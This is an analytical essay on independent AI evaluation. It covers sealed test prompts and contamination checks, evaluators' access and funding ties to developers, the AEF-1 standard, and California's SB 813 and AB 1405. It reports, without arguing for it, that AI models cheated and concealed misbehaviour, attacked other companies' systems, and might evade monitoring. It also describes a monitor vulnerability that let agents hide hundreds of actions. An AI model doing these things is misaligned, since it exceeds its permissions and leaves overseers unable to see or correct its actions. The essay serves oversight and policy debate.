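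The paper also describes a kind of leak that matters for every secret test. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the test questions have to be sent there, so the developer can keep them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. They also trained a small model on varying proportions of Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result is still decent evidence that training on similar questions can raise a score even if the developer never sees the exact ones.

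### Three current compromises

AILuminate, a safety test from the engineering consortium MLCommons, resembles the hospital's refusal test. It checks how models respond to requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons bought prompts from three suppliers and drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool. Developers can request one set for practice, and a tenth of that set is public. MLCommons keeps the other set secret for official scoring and holds more prompts in reserve to replace any that leak.

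When the practice and official sets are drawn at random from the same pool, comparing a model's scores on them can reveal memorisation. If a model's true refusal rate is about 98%, its scores on two random sets of 12,000 prompts should rarely differ by more than 0.4 points. A model that scores 98% on the practice set and 94% on the official one has almost certainly learned the practice prompts.

Outsiders can't make that comparison without MLCommons, though. MLCommons also keeps secret which AI models grade the answers, because a developer could otherwise use the same graders as a filter and score perfectly without being perfectly safe. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists the official test as the only version with publishable results, and a separate MLCommons policy prohibits publishing scores from the others. This stops developers from advertising a practice score as official. Applied literally,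 it would also stop a university from publishing evidence that an official score was too high. The public prompts' licence lets anyone reuse them, so it isn't clear how far the ban binds someone who hasn't signed an agreement.

NIST launched a different arrangement in July 2026. In its AI Technology Evaluation, outside experts supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with their uncertainty. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party, and it sells neither models nor training data. The programme launched with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, so the programme isn't yet evidence that the arrangement works for dangerous abilities. It also does more to keep questions from developers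 than to protect the public from bad questions, since neither document describes an outside check of the data.

Canada's AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should be as open as possible by default but vary the detail by audience. The public would get the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls, and developers would get the full details of weaknesses in their own models. The institute also recommends holding back some questions to detect contamination. It calls the number an open question, but thinks the share has to be large because a developer can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones.

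### A procedure for sealed questions

Each of these arrangements contains part of a workable procedure. Suppose a public body has a pool of 6,000 prompts for the hospital's refusal test and wants outsiders to trust a score without reading the prompts in advance.

The body first publishes its method, including the definition of a refusal, the harness, the instructions for graders, and an account of who wrote the prompts and which ones it rejected. If it has to hide the grading model for MLCommons' reason, it can still publish a set of graded answers for people to dispute. It also publishes 300 prompts from the pool as samples. Outsiders can then criticise the method and, if the samples are random, estimate the quality of the hidden prompts. If reviewers find nothing wrong with any of the 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pool have faults of the kind they looked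 for. When 42% of a pool has errors, as in FrontierMath, a random sample of 12 would be free of them only about once in 700 tries.

This reasoning fails if the body picks its best prompts as samples. To prevent that, it can publish a cryptographic hash of every prompt, then use an unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result, to select the samples.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Anyone who runs the program on the same file gets the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For the best current programs, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a different file that produces it. Someone could still guess a short prompt, hash the guess and look for a match. To prevent this, the body should add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it, and keep the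 number secret until it releases the prompt. Hashing each prompt separately lets the body release one without exposing the others.

The published hashes prove that the body didn't change the prompts afterwards, whether by swapping in easier ones for a favoured developer or by deleting ones that a famous model failed. They don't prove that the prompts were good, that the developer hadn't seen them, or that the laboratory used them. Epoch, for example, could have published valid hashes of FrontierMath with all its errors. The body might also hash several sets and later mention only the convenient one, so it should enter the hashes and the model's name in a dated public register before each test. The register would also record attempts that a developer would rather not disclose. If somebody finds a mistake in a prompt, the body can register a corrected version and publish both scores.

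The certifier then tests the model on 1,000 sealed prompts, and a second laboratory tests the same version on another 1,000 drawn from the same pool using the lottery number. If the certifier gets 98% and the second laboratory 91%, the difference is probably not due to luck in the choice of prompts, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2 points. The certifier's prompts may have leaked, or the two laboratories may work differently. They can find out which by swapping prompts and running the test again.

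| Explanation | Certifier, own prompts | Certifier, swapped prompts | Second laboratory, own prompts | Second laboratory, swapped prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The certifier's prompts leaked | 98% | 91% | 91% | 98% |
| The second laboratory is stricter | 98% | 98% | 91% | 91% |

Real results would be messier, and both explanations could be partly true. The second draw also can't show that a developer has trained its model on the general style of the pool, because both sets share that style. Detecting that kind of training requires prompts from new writers.

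Both laboratories have to avoid revealing the prompts during testing. The safest way is to run the model on their own computers, but developers rarely hand over their best models. Google DeepMind (2026) has announced a pilot with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and others that tests one of its smaller Gemini models on confidential questions in a "privacy-preserving environment". If such environments work, the developer won't see the questions and the testers won't get a copy of the model. Otherwise, a laboratory can ask the developer to promise not to keep the prompts, but it can't easily verify that promise, so it would be prudent to treat any prompt sent to a developer's servers as used.

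Finally, the body retires used prompts on a schedule, replaces them with new ones and publishes the old ones with their random numbers and the models' answers. Anyone can then match the prompts to the hashes, look for faults and rescore the answers. This is the only step that lets the general public check the questions that determined a certificate, but if the prompts stay sealed for a year, a flawed certificate could mislead hospitals for that long. Knowing that the prompts will be published should still make the body more careful when it writes them.

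New prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the laboratories should run several models on both sets before retiring any old prompts. Otherwise a drop from 98% to 95% could be due to a change in the test. Rotation also costs money every year, and the body needs the legal right to publish. MLCommons owns the AILuminate prompts and has reserved the right to release them. Epoch couldn't have followed this schedule for the 300 commissioned problems without written permission from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it measured.

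### Questions that should stay secret

Some retired prompts will be too dangerous to publish. A detailed question and answer about producing a nerve agent or a more contagious virus will stay dangerous, and the question alone may reveal which step most people fail at. The body should never publish these, or working designs for nuclear or radiological weapons. It can usually release a software attack once users have installed the fix, though hospitals are known to run old software for years. It can release a jailbreak after developers have retired the models it works on, provided it doesn't also work on their successors.

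For the permanently secret questions, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators built and validated the set, descriptive data about it, and perhaps invented examples that resemble the real ones. The full contents could go to carefully vetted people with a legitimate need for them. ISED names governments, independent oversight bodies and members of the international network of AI institutes as possible recipients of sensitive findings.

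These people would take the public's place in the procedure above. For example, biologists from another country's institute could visit the holder's secure site, choose questions at random, match them to the public hashes and check the answers. They would then publish how many questions they examined, how many had faults and what ties they have to the holder. The single-guardian argument for secrecy still mostly holds, because one site can keep the only copy while people from elsewhere inspect it.

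The public still has to trust the inspectors. After NIST's experience with the NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG, it would be unwise for all of them to answer to the government that holds the questions. Their agreement with the holder should also let them publish a bad verdict without its permission. Epoch couldn't even name its funder without permission.

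## How access and money tie evaluators to AI developers

Anyone can run a published refusal test on a publicly available model, but evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, switch off its filters or read its training records. Because the developer chooses who gets this access, a few evaluators can become the only ones whose reports are taken seriously, even if no law names them.

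### The same few names

In survey answers published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its independent testers, alongside the British and American government institutes. It had given its outside assessors early versions of o3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similarly short list of specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular) and says that evaluators "depend on company goodwill". METR and Apollo were again among the four outside assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026.

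Developers surely rehire evaluators partly for their skill, since few organisations can do this work and one that has done it well is a sensible choice for the next model. But a developer's choice of evaluators can make reports less critical even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that five evaluators with the same access would find one, two, three, four and five serious problems in a typical model. If the developer invites back only the three that find the fewest, the average number of problems reported falls from three to two. This can happen without the developer intending it, since it may simply find some evaluators easier to work with.

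Government institutes have a similar problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member of the International Network did in its three published joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper also covers twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access it needed were never more than partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to keep testing without relying on a supplier as part of independence. Still, an evaluator can write the questions and appear as a co-author without being able to repeat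 the test.

### What METR gave up to test GPT-5.6 Sol

For the report on GPT-5.6 Sol that contained the three time-horizon estimates, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. In return, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post.

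METR says it understood that the review was only to check for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But the understanding was informal, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

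METR based one of its main conclusions on information OpenAI had shared. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed this, because a company that catches small deceptions would probably catch larger ones too. This argument is reasonable if OpenAI shared a fair selection of incidents, but readers can't check whether it did. METR added that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade monitoring, and that ruling this out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

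METR got deeper access that summer, on tighter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building and that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

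The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They published embarrassing findings despite depending on OpenAI, but that dependence left readers unable to tell how much was missing.

### Employee-like access, as promised and as delivered

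In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, tried to settle some of the unresolved details with an open letter on 18 September.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at publication, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, which excludes organisations that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or that accept payment that depends on their findings. Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements. Evaluators should be open about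 their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company shouldn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would continue after such conclusions. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the heads of several evaluators signed without committing their organisations to refuse worse conditions.

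On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

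| What the Forum's letter asks for | What OpenAI's terms provide |
|---|---|
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, data and records for each assessment, and no access to internal Slack messages |
| Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview |
| Public findings and evidence, with narrow, time-limited redactions | OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
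| Several evaluators covering different risks | Four assessors with different tasks |

If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that access to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots". Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This clause is good because it lets readers see where OpenAI declined to confirm something, which they couldn't see in the summer's redacted summary.

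Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving the members of assessors' teams and for giving each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, says he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

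AI companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals. This justifies supervised devices and background checks, but it is a weaker reason for letting a company choose which of its employees an assessor may interview, since they all already know the secrets and the assessor has signed an agreement to keep them. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI picked credible assessors and useful questions but fell well short of Altman's promise. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

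### AEF-1, clause by clause

The Forum had already published a standard for evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no required refusal rate.

On independence, AEF-1 requires that the system provider has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (section 2.2). It also requires what Adan and colleagues call analytic autonomy, meaning that the evaluator decides what to examine, how to examine it and how to present the results.

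An evaluator needs to be able to make open-ended queries at least, and ideally to have access to the model's internals. In the hospital's refusal test, open-ended queries would let the evaluator try its own prompts and follow up on odd answers, instead of running a list the developer had agreed to. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.

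Section 2.4 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in them. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. AEF-1 also covers transparency about methods.

Evaluators wrote all this themselves. The reference list of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren, Charles Foster, George Balston, Seth Donoughe, Samira Nedungadi, Michael Chen and others. The Forum's letter lists Stosz as head of governance at Transluce, Foster as a member of METR's policy staff and Nedungadi as a head of engineering at SecureBio. Stosz also chairs the Forum, which Transluce founded. METR confirms in its *November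 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed.

The letter links to three early adopters, METR, Transluce and SecureBio, and each employs at least one of the authors. An evaluator fills in the checklist about its own work, which ISO would call a declaration, and nobody certifies the answers.

AEF-1 is free to download, but a group that wanted to publish a stricter version would need permission from the Forum or a licence. Lack of permission would be a smaller obstacle here than with test material, because copyright protects the wording and not the ideas. A critic could quickly write a new list of conditions, but would need longer to persuade METR or OpenAI to accept it.

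### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has made the most detailed criticism of these rules. After his first post about the Forum, people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. His second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), quotes the relevant clauses and lists what they miss.

Bak-Coleman's best point is that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator can truthfully answer "No" after leaving the developer last month or while considering its job offer. Journals usually ask about past years as well, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. During METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosure section, so METR did tell readers,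 as the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts arguably required. But he also found a former OpenAI employee credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and that report's checklist didn't mention the recent job. The general duty therefore hasn't always been enough, and adding a question about the past four years would fix most of the problem.

He also argues that AEF-1 doesn't bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. The wording he quotes from section 2.2 supports him, since it mentions only the provider of the system under evaluation. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, the evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's stake but wouldn't break section 2.2. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any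 control over Goodfire. The Forum's letter is stricter than AEF-1 because it rules out evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs, though it might still allow a minority stake like Anthropic's.

Neither document clearly covers an evaluator's donors. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The specific duties in the clauses he quotes concern the provider, its competitors and the evaluation staff, not a foundation whose founder owns AI shares. The general duty could cover such a donor if the evaluator considered the shareholding relevant. He also describes an evaluator who leaves an AI company after giving his shares to his sister, and says that no question on the checklist would reveal the transfer.

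The last objection is that AEF-1 can't resolve the conflict created by an evaluator's need for future access. An evaluator may hold no shares and accept no fee, yet still worry that the developer will deny it access after a harsh report. Disclosure barely helps, because every evaluator that needs access has this conflict and would disclose the same thing. The letter's ban on retaliation comes closer to addressing the problem, but a developer can decline to renew a four-month pilot and say that its priorities have changed. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would help more, as a similar change did when Gujarat's regulator assigned auditors to polluting plants instead of letting the plants choose them.

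Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations that AEF-1 covers "clearly captured", which is more than his evidence supports. He shows that the rules permit conflicts of interest and that a few exist, but not that any evaluator changed a finding because of one.

### Grants, investors and customers

The evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as an independent non-profit with American charitable status. METR is also a non-profit. Goodfire is a venture-funded company that raised $50 million in a round that Anthropic joined. Apollo's website promotes a product called Watcher. If AI developers became important customers for it, Apollo could have trouble meeting the letter's condition about other significant business.

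An evaluator that hopes to be bought has another possible conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an investor in another evaluator could notice that the developer being assessed might one day pay billions for the evaluator.

Grants let evaluators avoid direct payment from the developer. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the company under evaluation can't withdraw it, but they count a technology company's computing credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Bak-Coleman is much less reassured in his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He maps links between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they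 fund, and the evaluators those charities support. He also describes people moving between all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organisations he discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He asks whether we would trust an environmental watchdog that oil investors funded in this way.

The two views are compatible. A grant protects an evaluator from the developer until the grant runs out, and then the donor decides whether to renew it. A donor who owns part of an AI company could lose money from a damning report, although many donors fund this work because they fear AI and would probably welcome one. Bak-Coleman built his map with extensive help from AI and invites corrections. The map shows who is connected to whom, which is enough to justify fuller disclosure, but it can't show which way a connection influenced an evaluator. He takes a fair test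 for what to disclose from METR's own policy. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment.

### Evaluators writing their own rules

AEF-1 is self-regulation, since evaluators wrote the conditions and report on themselves. AI developers, at least, seem unlikely to have captured it, because they would hardly have asked for open-ended queries, ample time and evaluators who control their own conclusions. OpenAI also doesn't seem to feel bound by the Forum's documents, since it remarked that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

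Capture by the evaluators is more plausible. AEF-1 requires a good deal of developers, but it requires evaluators to disclose less about their own careers than an ordinary journal would. This is roughly what one would expect when people write rules for their colleagues, even if nobody planned it. AEF-1 could also disadvantage newcomers because, as Adan and colleagues point out, it presupposes an evaluator who already has access. If a government accepted only evaluations that met AEF-1, an evaluator that no developer had invited couldn't comply, however competent, and the present members would gain a legal advantage from a document they wrote. Carpenter's test would still require evidence that they intended this.

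The best defence of the Forum is that somebody had to set the first common rules. Without them, outside evaluators face what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a "lopsided power dynamic". A published minimum gives an evaluator negotiating alone something to point to when a developer offers less. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends learning from TÜV, the German technical inspection bodies, and creating trusted institutions before the first disaster. German boiler owners founded TÜV's earliest forerunner in the 1860s, so a respected inspectorate can grow out of self-regulation. But their association had a strong reason to be strict, because its members' own boilers could explode.

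AEF-1 looks like a necessary start with a predictable bias, and the people who wrote it should not have the last word on conflicts of interest. The EU's AI Office has already held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be, and published the European Commission report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. People harmed by AI have even less say than small evaluators do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

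### Fees, access and jobs

Of the ties between evaluators and developers, dependence on fees is the easiest for open methods to offset. A certifier tempted to rate a paying developer too favorably knows that outsiders can rerun a published test on the released model without the developer's cooperation.

Open methods help less with access. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI. One is that strong tests don't provoke a model into subverting its developers. If Apollo publishes its tests, outsiders can repeat some of them once the model is on sale. Another is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. The evidence for that is in OpenAI's logs, so outsiders without access to them couldn't check the claim even if Apollo published its method. Critics could still use the published method to see where Apollo had meant to look.

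An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer can favour it by scoring it generously or by not pursuing an awkward question. Rerunning a public test would expose the generous score, but not the decision to drop the question. Requiring evaluators to wait before working for a company they have assessed would address the problem more directly, but it would also make their jobs less attractive in a field where the companies can usually pay more.

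The closest substitute for rerunning an inspection, then, is a second inspector with the same access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, because familiarity can make repeated assessments too friendly. But each new team has to learn how the developer works. METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

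A later team could work faster and check its predecessors' work if it could read their notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer's control over records could undermine an assessment, and mentions placing notes in escrow with a neutral party. An authorised inspector could then compare a public report with what the first team had seen. In the summer pilot, the researchers' devices never left OpenAI's premises, so this comparison would have needed OpenAI's consent.

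## What current laws ask of AI auditors and their methods

Evaluators at OpenAI work on whatever terms OpenAI will accept, but legislators have begun to set some terms. California now has rules for who may audit AI, Illinois will make the largest developers hire an auditor every year, and the European Union requires checks on certain AI systems before anyone can sell them. None of these laws creates a single certifier or gives an outside laboratory the right to repeat a test.

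### SB 813 in its signed form

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law provides for the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown they can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable methods for doing so. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

Designation is close to what ISO calls accreditation, because the agency judges the auditor, not the model. The Act doesn't mention certificates or set a pass mark, so the hospital would still have to decide whether an IVO's 98% is enough.

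The Act doesn't limit the number of IVOs. Each applicant tells the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency has to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs, but it doesn't have to write a test. The state could therefore approve one IVO that uses blunt prompts and another that uses subtle ones. Newcomers can bring better methods without waiting for a committee, but the hospital can't safely compare one IVO's score with another's.

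The Act requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its procedures and criteria with existing audit standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability across regulatory and industry frameworks". Read literally, this means only that California's rules for auditors should resemble other rules for auditors. The agency could meet this requirement even if two auditors got different results for the same model, and no clause makes an IVO share the prompts, code or settings that another laboratory would need to repeat its tests. The agency could fix this without new legislation, because the Act lists only the minimum it must consider when choosing IVOs. For example, it could refuse to designate an auditor whose tests nobody else can re-run.

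Each IVO sends an annual report to the agency and the Legislature. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and lists any changes to its application, as well as any changes in funding or governance that affect its independence. An IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions in any published version, and keep the original for five years. These rules are sensible for test questions about pathogens, but "trade secrets" might also cover an ordinary refusal test that an IVO doesn't want its rivals to copy. Even an unredacted summary is unlikely to be detailed enough for anyone to repeat the work.

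IVOs may charge developers reasonable market rates, but may not accept fees that depend on the result. That rules out the old arrangement in which banks paid only for the credit ratings they used. A developer can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year, and the Act doesn't require it to disclose that it tried a stricter one first.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The main legal incentive is a clause about lawsuits over harm caused by AI. Under that clause, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is relevant to the case but not conclusive.

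Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says an audit can therefore help reduce a company's liability. It might, but the clause refers to any audit that took place, whatever its result, so an injured patient's lawyer could presumably cite a damning audit too. It is also unclear whether a method that an IVO proposed in its own application counts as a "standard identified" under the Act.

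### What California dropped along the way

The first version of SB 813 would have made an audit far more valuable to developers than the signed version does. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. A developer would then have wanted a certificate even if no buyer believed it, just as bond issuers wanted ratings that regulators recognised. With several certifiers to choose from, it would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient one, much stronger than under the signed version.

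By June 2026 the bill provided for a state commission instead. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, the commission would have written and published two kinds of standard: a "minimum compliance standard" for what a system needed to meet California law, and an "advanced safety standard" for what it needed to go substantially beyond it. IVOs would have used the advanced standard. Two of the seven commissioners would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would have been an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board.

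This version would have helped the hospital somewhat, since every IVO would have started from the same text and anyone could have read it. The commission would have had to review its standards every year, and outside experts could have submitted advanced standards for it to consider. Fixed seats would also have made it hard to pack the commission with new members, as the steel companies did with the fire protection association's meeting. But the bill didn't require the commission to supply prompts or scoring code, so IVOs following the same standard could still have got quite different scores.

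The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to evaluate standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also objected that the bill didn't say how the commission had to go about adopting standards or what legal force they would have. Both objections seem fair, though the Chamber's members include companies that the standards might have constrained. The committee itself suggested more staff, or working groups to draft individual standards.

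Before passing the bill at the end of August, the Legislature removed the commission but kept the working groups. These must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the Legislature. Some summaries of the bill are out of date. GovBuddy's, marked as verified on 15 September, still says that SB 813 creates a commission, although the signed text printed below it does not include one.

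### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measured a model's refusals for a hospital probably wouldn't have to register. Registration doesn't prove competence, because the state agency mostly publishes what auditors tell it and must say that it doesn't endorse them.

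The law's independence rules on employment are stricter than AEF-1's. Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. If METR's November assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit under this law, the evaluator who was discussing a job there would have had to stop the talks or leave the team. An auditor also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

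An auditor must turn down an audit if it has any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This could include a donor's shares or a rival developer's investment, both of which AEF-1 handles poorly. A reasonable fee from the audited company doesn't count.

The law still lets auditors start a job at the company they audited the day after finishing the audit. An earlier draft required a 12-month wait, but the signed text doesn't. An auditor who hopes for a job offer therefore only has to avoid mentioning it until the report is done.

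AB 1405 covers methods in slightly more detail than SB 813. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. They must also file an operating procedure that names the standards they use and gives the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The state will publish these procedures with trade secrets removed. The introduced version of the bill, the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1405* (2025), required procedures detailed enough for a third party to assess. That provision, the closest either bill came to requiring reproducibility, has been removed.

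The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must include the results and the documents needed to support them, and disclose any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor must keep these records for at least ten years. An investigator with the right records could therefore rescore a disputed refusal test long after the developer has retired the model.

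Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and reporting, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids making accountants follow two sets of rules, but they may have little experience of testing models, despite their profession's long experience of financial controls. The arrangement could also help large accounting firms take work away from specialists such as METR, which would have to satisfy the new rules in full.

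Neither law requires a company to buy an audit, but another California law, SB 1119, does. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and it requires independent child-safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### California's new deadlines and the November report

Nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had hacked other companies. The order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months before the law's deadline. It also moves the opening of the auditor registry from January 2029 to 1 December 2027. But it doesn't mention the ban on unregistered auditors, which takes effect in 2029 under a separate section of AB 1405. So for the registry's first 13 months,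 auditors should be able to work in California without registering.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, which the state published on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main ones. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The governor's advisers therefore want to restore a state role in writing standards, less than three months after the Legislature removed it.

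CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It also reports a recommendation that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The Gujarat experiment suggests that state assignment would reduce this pressure more than SB 813's rule on fees would.

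A less convincing idea is a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud service. Public computing power could help a university re-run a safety test if it also had the method and access to the model. But a surcharge that rises with the auditor's fee adds more to the price of a thorough audit than a hasty one. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise the same money without that effect.

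All of this still needs legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

### Illinois and its annual audits

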